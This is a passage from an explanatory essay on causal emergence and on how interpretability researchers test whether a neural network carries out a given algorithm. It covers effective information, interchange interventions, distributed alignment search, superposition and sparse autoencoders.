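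Version 2 also depends on two probabilities being exactly equal. Standard methods for inferring causes from data assume that such coincidences don't happen, and Spirtes and Scheines have to relax that assumption to allow for higher-level causes. The same kind of coincidence lets states of a Markov chain merge exactly. Without a reason for the equality, such as symmetry or selection, we should expect version 1.

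In *Causal Emergence*, Eberhardt and Lee (2022) connect this case to the pigeon. They read Yablo's proportional cause as the coarsest description on which every intervention is unambiguous. They accept that perfect unambiguity is too strict a requirement, and would allow a higher-level variable to merge states whose effects are very similar. How coarse the variable can be depends on the effect. Predicting exactly where a football will cross the goal line requires a very precise description of the kick, but a goalkeeper who only needs to know whether to dive left or right can use a much rougher one.

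### Real patterns

Daniel Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) proposes a test for whether a useful description, such as the goalkeeper's, picks out anything real. On this test, a pattern is real if it allows compression or prediction that the raw description doesn't. For example, listing the dots in a picture made of 10,000 black and white dots takes 10,000 bits. If the dots form regular stripes, except that a random 1% are the wrong colour, describing the stripes and then listing the exceptions takes about 800 bits, so the stripes are a real pattern. A picture of random dots has no description much shorter than the full list.

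Dewhurst quotes a more exact version by James Ladyman and Don Ross, which has two conditions. First, the pattern must support predictions about new cases from at least one physically possible point of view. Second, the pattern must encode something more efficiently than a dot-by-dot list does, and some aspect of that thing must be impossible to track from that point of view without the pattern.

The mention of a point of view does make reality relative to a purpose to some extent. Someone who can tolerate a few wrong dots may leave out the 800 bits of exceptions and keep only the stripes, while someone restoring the picture needs both. A diner watching the waiter should think about the waiter's goals, but a neurologist examining the waiter's tremor should consider more than his goals. Dewhurst notes that Holly Andersen, who defends the objectivity of patterns, also accepts that people with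 different goals may divide the world into different patterns.

However, a purpose determines only what needs predicting and how much error is acceptable, not whether a given description succeeds. For example, whether a cup of tea contains an even or odd number of molecules doesn't help predict its temperature, however much someone wants it to. So real patterns are relative to purposes, roughly as good tools are, but whether a tool works for a given purpose is still a matter of fact.

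A real pattern need not be a cause. A barometer's readings are compressible and predict the weather, but they don't cause it. To find causes, we need to intervene as well as look for patterns.

### Effective information

Erik Hoel has proposed a measure of causal information. In *When the map is better than the territory* (2016), he argues that a higher-level description can sometimes carry more of it than a complete lower-level one, which he calls causal emergence. If so, the lower level can be causally weaker than the higher one, the reverse of Kim's view.

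The measure is called effective information, or EI. Imagine setting a system to each of its *n* states equally often and recording what it does next. Let *E*ᵢ be the probabilities of the next states after setting it to state *i*, and let *Ē* be the average of these over all *n* states. Then

EI = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *D*(*E*ᵢ ‖ *Ē*),

where *D*(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*q*) measures in bits how much one set of probabilities differs from another. EI is high when different interventions reliably have different effects. For a light switch that always works, it is 1 bit. For a dial with 256 settings that give 256 levels of brightness, it is 8 bits.

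Now take a system with four states. If it is in state 1, 2 or 3, it moves to state 1, 2 or 3 with probability ⅓ each. If it is in state 4, it stays there.

At the fine level, the average *Ē* gives each state a probability of ¼. For states 1, 2 and 3, the difference from this average is log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits. For state 4, it is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. So

EI = (3 × 0.415 + 2)/4 ≈ 0.81 bits.

At the coarse level, we merge states 1, 2 and 3 into a single state. The system then has two states and never leaves the one it starts in. The average distribution over next states gives each state a probability of ½. Each state's own distribution differs from that average by 1 bit, so EI is 1 bit, which is higher than at the fine level.

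Hoel explains such results by splitting EI into two factors, size and effectiveness. Size is log₂ *n*, which falls from 2 bits to 1 when we merge the states. Effectiveness is determinism minus degeneracy. Determinism is high if each state leads reliably to a particular next state, and degeneracy is high if many states lead to the same one. In this example degeneracy is zero at both levels, but merging removes the noise, so effectiveness rises from 0.41 to 1. Hoel compares this to an error-correcting code, which sends fewer messages but gets them through reliably. The gap between levels can be much larger, since if 999 states move at random among themselves and one stays put, EI is about 0.01 bits at the fine level and still 1 bit at the coarse level.

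### The choice of interventions

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks the gain comes from weighting the states differently at the two levels, which he calls a "normalization issue" in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*. Setting each of the four fine states equally often means setting the merged state three-quarters of the time. If we use those weights at the coarse level, it also scores 0.81 bits. If we instead set state 4 half the time and each of the others one-sixth of the time, both levels score 1 bit. With matching weights, a coarse description can equal a fine one but never beat it, because the fine state determines the coarse one.

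Hoel replies in *a primer on causal emergence* (The Intrinsic Perspective) that matching weights lead to absurdities. To measure how strongly a light switch controls a bulb, an experimenter would have to count the arrangements of atoms that correspond to "up" and to "down". In practice, experimenters try each position equally often. Similarly, a medical trial randomises patients between treatments regardless of how many microscopic states each treatment covers.

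This is a good defence of using equal weights to study the switch, but a weaker one of comparing the result with a number from a different set of interventions and concluding that the higher level has more causation. Hoel concedes that nobody has proved that EI is the only right measure.

*Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) reports that coarse descriptions also score higher on other measures of causation. But it confirms Aaronson's point about EI, because coarse descriptions showed no overall gain in EI when the calculation used the states' actual probabilities. The later version of the theory in *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) works more directly with determinism and degeneracy, but still averages over a probability distribution of causes that someone has to choose.

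Eberhardt and Lee raise a more damaging objection: maximising EI can merge states with quite different effects. In one of their examples, state 1 leads to state 3 with probability 0.2, state 2 leads there with probability 0.1, and state 3 never changes. EI is very slightly higher with states 1 and 2 merged (0.6788 bits against 0.6787), so the merged description is better by Hoel's standard. But setting the system to the merged state is ambiguous, just as setting total cholesterol is. Hoel's method avoids the ambiguity by averaging over the fine states with equal weights, which gives a probability of 0.15 of reaching state 3. Eberhardt and Lee point out that if one way of realising a higher-level state kills an animal and another leaves it alive, the average effect is a condition halfway between dead and alive, which neither produces.

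A good grouping can also have lower EI than the fine level. The original three-state chain in the discussion of closure had two groupings with exact laws. Its EI is about 0.15 bits at the fine level, but 0.12 bits with A and C merged and 0.03 bits with A and B merged. Neither grouping counts as causal emergence by Hoel's standard, even though lower-level information would not improve either grouping's predictions.

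The answer can even depend on how often someone observes the system. Eberhardt and Lee give another three-state chain in which states 1 and 2 each lead to state 3 with probability 0.5. EI is highest with those two states merged when it is calculated over one step, but with all three kept apart when it is calculated over two. Yet the merged states obey an exact law in both cases, because states 1 and 2 also have the same probability, 0.25, of leading to state 3 after two steps. Eberhardt and Lee attribute the change in EI's result to the equal weights, which come from the experimenter and may be unrelated to how the system normally behaves.

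According to *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026), some later work requires the higher-level state to predict the lower-level state to within a set accuracy, as well as having high EI. This would rule out very crude groupings, but it also penalises a higher level for leaving out detail, even irrelevant detail.

So EI doesn't show that higher levels have extra causal power, but a higher-level variable can be a cause without it. The redness Sophie responds to counts as a cause because changing it would change what she does, and because the exact shade of red makes no further difference.

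### Four tests for a causal unit

These cases suggest four tests for whether a higher-level variable is a causal unit. All four are matters of degree, and a variable can pass them for one effect and fail them for another.

A variable passes the test of unambiguous intervention if the effect of changing it doesn't depend on how the change is made. Total cholesterol fails this test in version 1. Suppose a researcher believes that some set of a language model's activations represents "the subject is plural". The researcher could set those activations to a plural value in many ways, for example by copying them from sentences about keys, dogs or senators, and each way should make "are" more likely by about the same amount. The test shouldn't include every conceivable way of making the change, because then even temperature would fail. Eberhardt and Lee note that the air in a room could have the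 right average energy for 80°F but with the energy spread very unevenly, and it would then have unusual effects. Such states are extremely rare in air, but an intervention on a language model can easily produce activations that would never occur naturally.

A variable screens off lower-level detail from an effect if, once we know the variable, that detail adds little to our predictions of the effect. Closure is a similar condition, but it concerns the variable's own future instead of a chosen effect. A variable can have an unambiguous effect without screening off lower-level detail. For instance, a model might store whether the subject is singular or plural in two places and use both copies to choose the verb. Changing one copy might always have the same modest effect on the verb, even though the other copy still matters a great deal.

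A variable is stable if it keeps its role across inputs, contexts and reruns of the method that found it. If a variable labeled "plural subject" controls the verb in statements but not in questions, it is narrower than its label. Reruns matter because many methods for finding such variables start from random numbers. If a second run on the same model finds different variables, at least some of what the first run found may be due to the method. Groupings chosen by EI have a similar weakness if they change when someone observes the system every two steps instead of every step.

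Economy requires the map that defines the variable to be much simpler than the computation it describes. Without this requirement, we could take all of a model's activations halfway through its layers and define a variable as "the word that the remaining layers will rank highest", which would pass the other three tests perfectly. Any way of setting this variable to "are" makes the model rank "are" highest, and no further detail about the activations helps to predict the top-ranked word. This is true for every input and every rerun, but only because computing the variable means running the rest of the model. Geiger and colleagues discuss a similar long-standing worry that, with few enough restrictions on the map, almost any physical system would count as carrying out almost any computation.

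## Testing whether a network carries out a given algorithm

Suppose a neural network adds three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, and never makes a mistake. It might add *a* to *b* and then add *c*, or it might start with *b* and *c*, or it might use some unfamiliar method. Researchers can't tell which from its answers, because they would be the same in every case. But they can change something inside the network and check whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm they are testing for. The theory behind this test is called causal abstraction.

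The theory of causal abstraction is older than its use on language models. During the 2010s, Krzysztof Chalupka, Pietro Perona and Frederick Eberhardt (who also criticised Hoel's measure) developed ways to group fine-grained variables into higher-level causes. In 2017, Paul Rubenstein and colleagues defined when causal models at two levels of detail are consistent, and in 2019 Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern defined a stricter relation, constructive abstraction. Atticus Geiger and colleagues applied these ideas to neural networks from 2020 onwards. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives the general theory and traces the basic idea to 1961 work by Albert Ando and Herbert Simon, who also wrote the parable of the two watchmakers.

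### When interventions match

In this theory, a causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the values of others. A network is a causal model whose variables are its inputs, activations and outputs, and whose rules are its arithmetic. An algorithm is also a causal model, but a much smaller one. For example, the algorithm (*a* + *b*) + *c* has one intermediate variable, the sum *S* = *a* + *b*, and its output is *S* + *c*.

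An alignment map connects the two models. It specifies which activations stand for *S*, and which value of *S* each setting of those activations stands for. (The name has nothing to do with aligning AI with human values.) Write *τ* for the map from states of the network to states of the algorithm, *i* for an intervention on the network, and *ω*(*i*) for the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

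*τ*(state of the network after *i*) = state of the algorithm after *ω*(*i*)

for every intervention *i* that has a counterpart. This is the commuting diagram from the discussion of closure, with interventions in place of steps in time. Feeding in an input also counts as an intervention, so the condition covers ordinary behaviour too.

In a constructive abstraction, each variable of the algorithm has its own set of activations, the sets don't overlap, and the map ignores any activations left over. Geiger and colleagues prove that three operations are enough to build any such map: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of one variable. Describing scarlet and crimson targets both as red is an example of merging values.

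### An interchange intervention

Suppose we run the algorithm (*a* + *b*) + *c* on a base input, (1, 2, 3). The first sum is 3 and the output is 6. On a source input, (4, 5, 6), the first sum is 9 and the output is 15. If we then run the algorithm on the base input again but set the first sum to 9, the output is 9 + 3 = 12, which neither input gives on its own.

In an interchange intervention, the experimenter chooses the activations that are supposed to hold the first sum, runs the network on the source, and records them. The experimenter then runs the network on the base, overwrites those activations with the recorded values, and lets the rest of the network finish as usual. If the output is 12, the network has done what the algorithm predicts. A post by the Stanford AI Lab describes the same test with other numbers.

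Other outputs are informative as well.

| Output after the swap | What the swapped activations might carry |
|---|---|
| 6 | Nothing that affects the answer |
| 9 | One of the three numbers |
| 12 | Two of the numbers, or their sum |
| 15 | All three numbers, or the final answer |

A single output of 12 is therefore weak evidence. Each source number is 3 more than the base number it replaces, so swapping activations that carried *b* + *c* would also give 12, since 1 + 5 + 6 = 12. A source of (10, 20, 30) would distinguish the two cases, because swapping *a* + *b* would give 33 and swapping *b* + *c* would give 51.

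Using many sources also helps with the test of unambiguous intervention. Sources that begin with 4 and 5, 1 and 8, or 7 and 2 all have a first sum of 9, so transplanting activations from any of them should have the same effect. If it doesn't, the activations carry something besides the sum that changes the effect.

Even a match on every pair of inputs doesn't show that the activations hold the sum of *a* and *b*. They could hold *a* and *b* as two separate numbers for a later layer to add, and the network would still give the predicted answer every time. The first sum would still be a legitimate abstraction, but the network would do the addition later than the map suggests. We could check by looking for a smaller part of those activations that changes *a* alone.

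A mismatch shows that some part of the proposal is wrong, but not which part. The algorithm may be wrong, or the first sum may be in another layer, or it may be spread across activations in a way the map doesn't allow for.

Mismatches can also occur when the algorithm looks obviously right. Geiger and colleagues describe a tiny network that finds the larger of two positive numbers, *x* and *y*. One neuron computes *x* − *y*, another computes *y* − *x*, and each gives zero if its result is negative. A third computes *x* + *y*. The output is half the sum of these three values. For 5 and 3, the neurons have the values 2, 0 and 8, so the output is 5.

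The first two neurons carry the gap between *x* and *y*. Geiger and colleagues present a yes-or-no variable, "*x* is larger", as an abstraction of these neurons, with the variable deciding whether the network outputs *x* or *y*. This algorithm gives the right answer for every input, but it fails an interchange intervention. If we put the two neurons' values from a run on 1 and 9, which are 0 and 8, into a run on 5 and 3, the yes-or-no algorithm treats *y* as larger and predicts 3. The network outputs (0 + 8 + 8)/2 = 8. An algorithm that adds the gap to the sum of the inputs and halves the result correctly predicts 8. "*x* is larger" has the same problem as total cholesterol, because the effect of setting it depends on how one sets it.

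Large networks rarely match any simple algorithm perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

IIA = (number of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts) / (number of swaps tried).

If every source is the same as its base, the intervention changes nothing and IIA equals ordinary accuracy. When the sources differ from their bases, IIA is a harder test, and a network with perfect accuracy can have a lower IIA, as the network for larger numbers does with the yes-or-no algorithm.

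### Variables that share neurons

Constructive abstraction assumes that each variable has neurons to itself. An example from Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, shows how this can go wrong. A network receives *p* and *q*, which are each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. It has two neurons:

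*h*₁ = 0.94*p* − 0.34*q*

*h*₂ = 0.34*p* + 0.94*q*

It outputs "true" if *h*₁ + *h*₂ is more than 1.8. This always works, since the sum is 1.88 when both inputs are 1 and at most 1.28 otherwise.

If *h*₁ carries *p* and *h*₂ carries *q*, then transplanting *h*₁ from the source (1, 1) into the base (0, 1) should change the answer to "true". But *h*₁ is 0.60 in the source and *h*₂ is 0.94 in the base, so the total after the swap is only 1.54 and the answer stays "false".

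The network does represent *p* and *q* separately, though, in a coordinate system rotated by 20 degrees from its two neurons. If we rotate the pair of activations back by 20 degrees, swap the first coordinate and undo the rotation, the total is 1.88 and the answer is "true". In a distributed abstraction like this one, each variable has its own part of the activation space after a change of coordinates, and one neuron can help represent several variables.

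The example also shows why an IIA means little without a baseline. There are 16 ways to pair a base with a source. Swapping *h*₁ gives the predicted answer in 15 of them, an IIA of 0.94, even though the alignment is wrong. With the rotation, all 16 give the predicted answer. The predicted answer is "false" in 12 of the 16 cases, so a network that always answered "false" would score 0.75.

### Distributed alignment search

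Nobody can guess the right rotation for thousands of activations. Geiger and colleagues therefore introduced distributed alignment search, or DAS, which learns one:

1. Choose an algorithm and use it to work out the correct output for a large number of swaps.
2. Choose where in the network to look for a variable, usually one layer and one token position, and how many dimensions, *k*, to give it.
3. For each pair of inputs, run the network on both, rotate the two activation vectors, copy *k* coordinates from the source to the base, rotate back, and let the network finish.
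4. Adjust the rotation, by the same kind of gradual optimisation that trains networks, so that the outputs move closer to the algorithm's predictions. The network's own weights stay fixed.
5. Measure IIA on pairs of inputs that played no part in the training.

If the columns of a matrix *R* are the *k* chosen directions, all of length one and at right angles to each other, the swap is

*h*_new = *h*_base + *R* *R*ᵀ(*h*_source − *h*_base).

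Everything outside those directions keeps its value from the base. Because *k* is a guess, researchers often try several values. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) describes keeping the one that gives the best results. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a more general version, in which any reversible function can replace the rotation.

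### The first results

The original test case was hierarchical equality, a task that psychologists have long used to study reasoning about relations. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if the objects match within both pairs or within neither. For example, (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, and (A, B, C, C) is false. The natural algorithm checks whether the objects in each pair match, then compares the two results.

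Geiger and colleagues trained small networks that solved this task perfectly, then searched for the two intermediate results. In the first layer, DAS found them with an IIA of up to 1.00, where chance is about 0.50. The best alignment that gave each result its own neurons scored 0.60 in a direct search, and 0.73 when they took the one nearest the rotation. By the third layer, even DAS scored close to chance, presumably because the network had already combined the two results. These figures are somewhat inflated because each is the best of three runs and was measured on the pairs used to train the rotation.

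They also checked for the problem of separately stored numbers. In the equality networks, they couldn't split the "left pair matches" variable to find the identity of the first object, which suggests that the network had reduced two objects to one relation. BERT, an early transformer language model, gave the opposite result. It had learned to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a variable for whether the first word implies the second, with an IIA of 1.00. But this variable split almost perfectly into the identities of the two words, so BERT had kept both words there, which the perfect IIA hadn't revealed.

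In another check, they ran DAS on networks with random weights, which answered at chance. DAS found nothing in the small networks, but the IIA rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. A big enough network contains accidental structure that a search can exploit. This is part of the objection that too many descriptions fit.

*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to Alpaca, a chatbot-style model with 7 billion parameters. Alpaca had to say yes only if a price fell between two limits, such as $1.30 and $8.55, and it was right 85% of the time. The paper compared four algorithms that would each solve the task perfectly.

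| Proposed algorithm | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Check the lower limit, and leave the upper limit to the last step | 0.90 | About 0.50 |
| Check each limit separately, then combine the results | 0.86 | About 0.50 |
| Find the midpoint of the limits, then the price's distance from it | 0.70 | About 0.60 |
| Carry both limits forward as one interval | 0.72 | About 0.60 |

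The two successful algorithms are compatible, because dropping a variable from the second gives the first. The rotation also worked when the limits changed. Wu and colleagues trained one with limits of 5.49 and 8.49 dollars, then used it unchanged with limits of 2.51 and 5.51, and the best IIA was 0.95. On a copy of the model with random weights, the search scored up to 0.69, about what a program would score by always giving the most common answer, and this fell to zero in the transfer tests. For a model this size, a good score on the original task is much less convincing than one that stays high when the task changes.

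Before running any of these tests, researchers must propose an algorithm, restrict the kinds of alignment map that count, and decide which inputs to include. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls the approach "what-then-where" because researchers propose the algorithm before searching for it. Wu and colleagues accept that an algorithm with a perfect score might not be the only correct abstraction, and that a failed search doesn't prove there is nothing to find. Three studies from 2026 each raise problems with one or more of these choices.

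### What month is six months after August?

Language models tend to represent the months as points around a circle, like the hours on a clock face. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, tested whether Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, finds the month six months after August by moving halfway round this circle. They found that it instead adds 6 and 8 to get 14, as if August were just the number 8, and only later turns 14 into February.

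The model's mistakes suggest that it does not add months by moving around a circle, where going past December should be no harder than going past June. The model is always right when the sum is 12 or less, but it is right only 55% of the time when the sum is larger and the answer wraps into a new year.

For each of four tasks (months, weekdays, hours and plain addition), Feucht and colleagues collected 4,096 pairs of prompts that the model answered correctly, trained DAS on 3,584 of them and tested it on the other 512. Just before the feed-forward step of layer 18, at the last token of the prompt, they could swap either the starting month or the number of months to add, with an IIA above 0.95. The same was true of weekdays and hours. Immediately after that step, the IIA for the starting month fell by about 80 points, and after the layer they could swap the answer itself with an IIA of 1.00.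 So the model seems to combine the starting month and the number of months to add in this step.

Those results fit the circle as well as they fit addition, so Feucht and colleagues also made swaps between tasks. They took the relevant activations from "6+8=" and put them into a question about months, which should produce "February". For months, this worked about as often as the model normally answers such questions correctly, and for all three kinds of question it worked at least 40% of the time. They also put activations from "six months after August" into an addition problem. Swaps from month questions gave the predicted sum, here 14, in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were too high by exactly 100, such as 114, and the model never answered with a month.

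Sums of 3 and 15 both correspond to March, but after a swap they led to different numbers, so at this stage the model has not yet reduced the sum to a number from 1 to 12. For month questions that the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, 63% of swaps revealed the correct sum. In those cases, the model had added correctly but then failed to convert the result into a month.

A success rate of 40% or 60%, though lower than an IIA of 0.95, is better evidence for the algorithm. Feucht and colleagues had trained each rotation on only one task, so the training did not make month questions and sums interchangeable.

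They also traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in layer 18. Setting these neurons to zero cut the model's accuracy at addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the others in the layer to zero left it at 86%. As the sum increases, each of the 28 neurons' responses repeats with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Two of them, for example, track whether the sum is odd or even. The account is unusually complete for a study of a language model, but it covers only one model and only counting forwards, and it doesn't explain how the model converts a sum of 14 into February.

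### Finding the inputs where an algorithm holds

An IIA of 0.78 could mean that an algorithm is roughly right for all inputs, or that it is exactly right for some and wrong for others. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for distinguishing these cases. The method keeps only the inputs that the network answers correctly, and links two inputs if swaps in both directions give the outputs the algorithm predicts. It then looks for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked, and trains a classifier to recognise other inputs that belong to the group.

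They first tried it on a small GPT-2 model they had trained to evaluate "(*A* and *B*) or *C*", where *A*, *B* and *C* are comparisons between symbols in the prompt. DAS found a place in a middle layer that seemed to hold the final answer, with an IIA of 0.78. The method sorted the inputs by whether "*A* and *B*" was true. When "*A* and *B*" is false, the final answer equals *C*, which suggested that this place held only *C*.

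We can check whether that accounts for the score by calculating the expected IIA. Each comparison was true half the time. If *C* is true in the source, the predicted and actual outputs are both "true". If *C* is false, the outputs agree only when the base and the source have the same value for "*A* and *B*", which has a probability of 5/8. The expected IIA is therefore ½ + ½ × 5/8 ≈ 0.81, close to the 0.78 that Li and colleagues found. They then gave "*A* and *B*" its own variable and repeated the process until they had recovered the whole algorithm, starting from only the final answer.

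The second case was Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small model from Google. Each prompt listed ten events, such as John filling a cup with beer, and then asked who had filled the cup. One hypothesis is that the model finds the answer by storing the event's position in the list. Only 24% of input pairs had links. The hypothesis worked well for the first three events and the last, and badly for the six in between. A classifier that used only the position picked out inputs with an IIA of 0.90, and one that used features of the model's activations picked out inputs with an IIA of 0.98. So position is a good candidate for a causal unit at the ends of the list, but the model must find the answer some other way in the middle.

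The third case shows a risk in choosing inputs this way. Li and colleagues looked in Llama-3.1-8B for a variable that holds the language spoken in a city, separately from other facts such as its country. IIA was only 0.143 overall, but about 0.98 among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones. The cities in each group share a language, so under the algorithm, a swap within a group should change nothing. Activations unrelated to language could pass that test, much as a variable that never changes is trivially closed. Li and colleagues also conclude that the model's activations at this place separate a few large clusters of cities and don't represent language in general. Restricting the inputs is informative only if the variable still varies among those that remain, as *C* did in the first group of the logic task, where it could be true or false.

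### Comparing networks without naming an algorithm

For many tasks, nobody has an algorithm to propose. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask the easier question of whether two networks use the same algorithm, whatever it is. They make variants of each network by altering parts that play no role in the behaviour. Then they check whether a network's activations are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the other network, measuring closeness by how well a linear map can turn one set of activations into the other. The score is 1 if the variant is closer only about half the time, as expected when the two networks share an algorithm, and 0 if the variant is always closer.

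Sun and Toneva calibrated this on networks whose algorithms were known. The networks had to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 networks for each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so their behaviour hardly distinguished them. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms.

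They then tested two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which should end with "Mary". Earlier studies had found that the two families solve this problem in different ways. The average scores agree with this: they were 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. This is weaker evidence than the test with lists, because models in one family also share their training data and general design, and either could make their activations similar for reasons unrelated to the algorithm. If the method holds up, researchers could study a small model and apply what they learn to a larger one.

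Sun and Toneva also applied the method to two different tasks in GPT-2, predicting the next token and naming parts of speech. The score was 0.48 over all tokens. It was higher for full stops, question marks and closing brackets, which depend more on grammar, but no higher than average for articles and prepositions. The method doesn't reveal what the shared process is. It also needs some prior knowledge of which parts of a network matter, because without it there is no safe way to make the variants.

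It also doesn't remove the need to restrict the alignment maps. Sun and Toneva consider two extremes. If the proposed algorithm is the network itself and only one map is allowed, no other network can carry out the same algorithm. If the algorithm is a single step from input to output and any map is allowed, every network with the right behaviour carries it out. Useful claims lie between these extremes, and where they lie depends on which maps are allowed.

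Rotations are a popular compromise, but there are arguments for allowing more general transformations. Wu and colleagues note that DAS could miss a variable that a network encodes in a highly non-linear way. For example, a model might store a month as an angle on a circle, and then no fixed set of directions would separate the month from the circle's radius. Geiger and colleagues, in *Causal Abstraction*, worry that assuming linear representations may rule out real structure, and would leave the choice of units to experiment.

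The argument for using only rotations is that a sufficiently flexible map could itself do the computation that researchers hope to find in the network, as in the earlier example of a variable defined by running all the remaining layers. A rotation can't do that, because it only mixes activations in fixed proportions. But although a rotation is simple in form, it can have many parameters. The one that Wu and colleagues trained for Alpaca contains 16.8 million numbers, and it was used to find a variable with two possible values.

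## Neurons, features and circuits as candidate units

Distributed alignment search requires researchers to propose an algorithm before the search begins. Most research on the insides of language models instead starts with a kind of unit. Researchers work out what each unit responds to and what it changes, and only then try to assemble an explanation. They have mainly used single neurons, features (usually directions in activation space) and circuits, which link neurons or features together.

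### Why researchers gave up on neurons

The neuron is the obvious first candidate. Its value is a single number, so the map that defines it is about as simple as it could be, and everyone who looks at the same model finds the same neurons. A neuron can also be set to a given value in only one way, so an intervention on it isn't ambiguous in the way that setting someone's total cholesterol is.

It was hard to say what a neuron's value meant. In InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata (2026) recalls two attempts to interpret them in 2023. Anthropic researchers graded neurons in a small one-layer model on a scale that went up to 14, and the median neuron scored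 0 because the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. Cammarata's own project at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure.

The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity. Polysemanticity is an observation about what neurons respond to, and it can occur without superposition. For example, the small network that stored *p* and *q* at an angle of 20 degrees to its two neurons had polysemantic neurons even though it had only two features to store.

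To see how superposition could work, suppose a network has two neurons and three features. It can represent the features as three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and read each one by measuring how far the activations extend in its direction. If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the readings are 1, −½ and −½. A non-linear step that turns negative numbers into zero leaves 1, 0 and 0, which are the correct strengths. If two features are present, each with strength 1, the readings are ½, ½ and −1, so both seem half as strong as they are. If all three are present with strength 1, they cancel out and every reading is 0. The arrangement therefore works well only if the features rarely occur together.

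Large networks have room for many more features. The residual stream in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions, and two directions chosen at random in a space that size typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction. A network could represent far more than 4,096 features if it can tolerate a little interference between them. Each neuron would then contain small parts of many features, and researchers would need to disentangle the features before studying them.

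### Features and sparse autoencoders

The usual way to disentangle them relies on the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that a model represents a concept as a direction in activation space, and that the concept is more strongly present the further the activations extend in that direction. A vector of activations *x* is then approximately a sum

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …,

where each *d* is a direction, each *f* is a strength, and *b* is a constant. For any given token, nearly all the strengths are zero. The hypothesis may be only partly true, since a circle of months or weekdays needs at least two directions.

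Nobody has a list of the directions, so researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder or SAE, to find them. It converts *x* into a long list of strengths *f*(*x*), then converts the list back into an approximation of *x*, written *x̂*. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the formulas:

*f*(*x*) = *σ*(*W*_enc *x* + *b*_enc)

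*x̂* = *W*_dec *f*(*x*) + *b*_dec

Here *σ* sets negative values to zero, and in the TopK version it keeps only the *k* largest. Each column of *W*_dec is the direction of one feature. Training reduces the loss

*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* *S*(*f*(*x*)).

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises the use of many features, often by adding up their strengths, and *λ* sets the balance between the two. The loss does not measure what the features mean or what the language model does with the activations afterwards. Researchers label the features later, usually by reading the passages that activate each one most.

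Leask and colleagues studied sparse autoencoders of eight sizes for GPT-2 Small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions. The smallest had 768 features and the largest had 98,304, but on average only 35 to 44 were active at once. Reconstruction error fell each time the number of features doubled, from 2.72 to 1.14 overall, so there was no obvious size at which to stop.

Leask and colleagues asked whether any size of SAE gives the right features. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning the units don't break down into smaller ones. They tested for completeness by moving features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. For example, the SAE with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", but the SAE with 768 had nothing similar. Adding features that lacked a counterpart in the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstructions, so it had been missing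 something. Features that already had a counterpart tended to make the reconstructions worse, because the SAE then counted the same thing twice.

Larger SAEs are more complete but less atomic, and the loss function helps explain why. Suppose a model represents "blue" and "square" as two perpendicular unit vectors. An SAE with a feature for each must activate both at strength 1 to represent a blue square, which adds 2*λ* to the loss. A single "blue square" feature that points midway between them gives the same vector at strength √2 and adds only 1.41*λ*. With three colours and three shapes, a large enough SAE can lower its loss by learning the nine combinations instead of the six features that the model uses.

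To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a small SAE on the feature directions of a large one. It broke down the feature for Albert Einstein into pieces for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. It broke down the feature for rugby into sports, sports leagues, Ireland and words that start with R. Given descriptions of a feature's pieces, GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, picked the original feature from five options 73% of the time. But the pieces explained only 55% of the variation in the feature directions, so the breakdown is far from exact.

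### Changing the random seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested uniqueness in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training several SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed for each SAE's initial weights. Two SAEs can list the same features in a different order, so they used an algorithm to pair the features in a way that made the pairs as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner when matched by encoder weights as when matched by decoder weights, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

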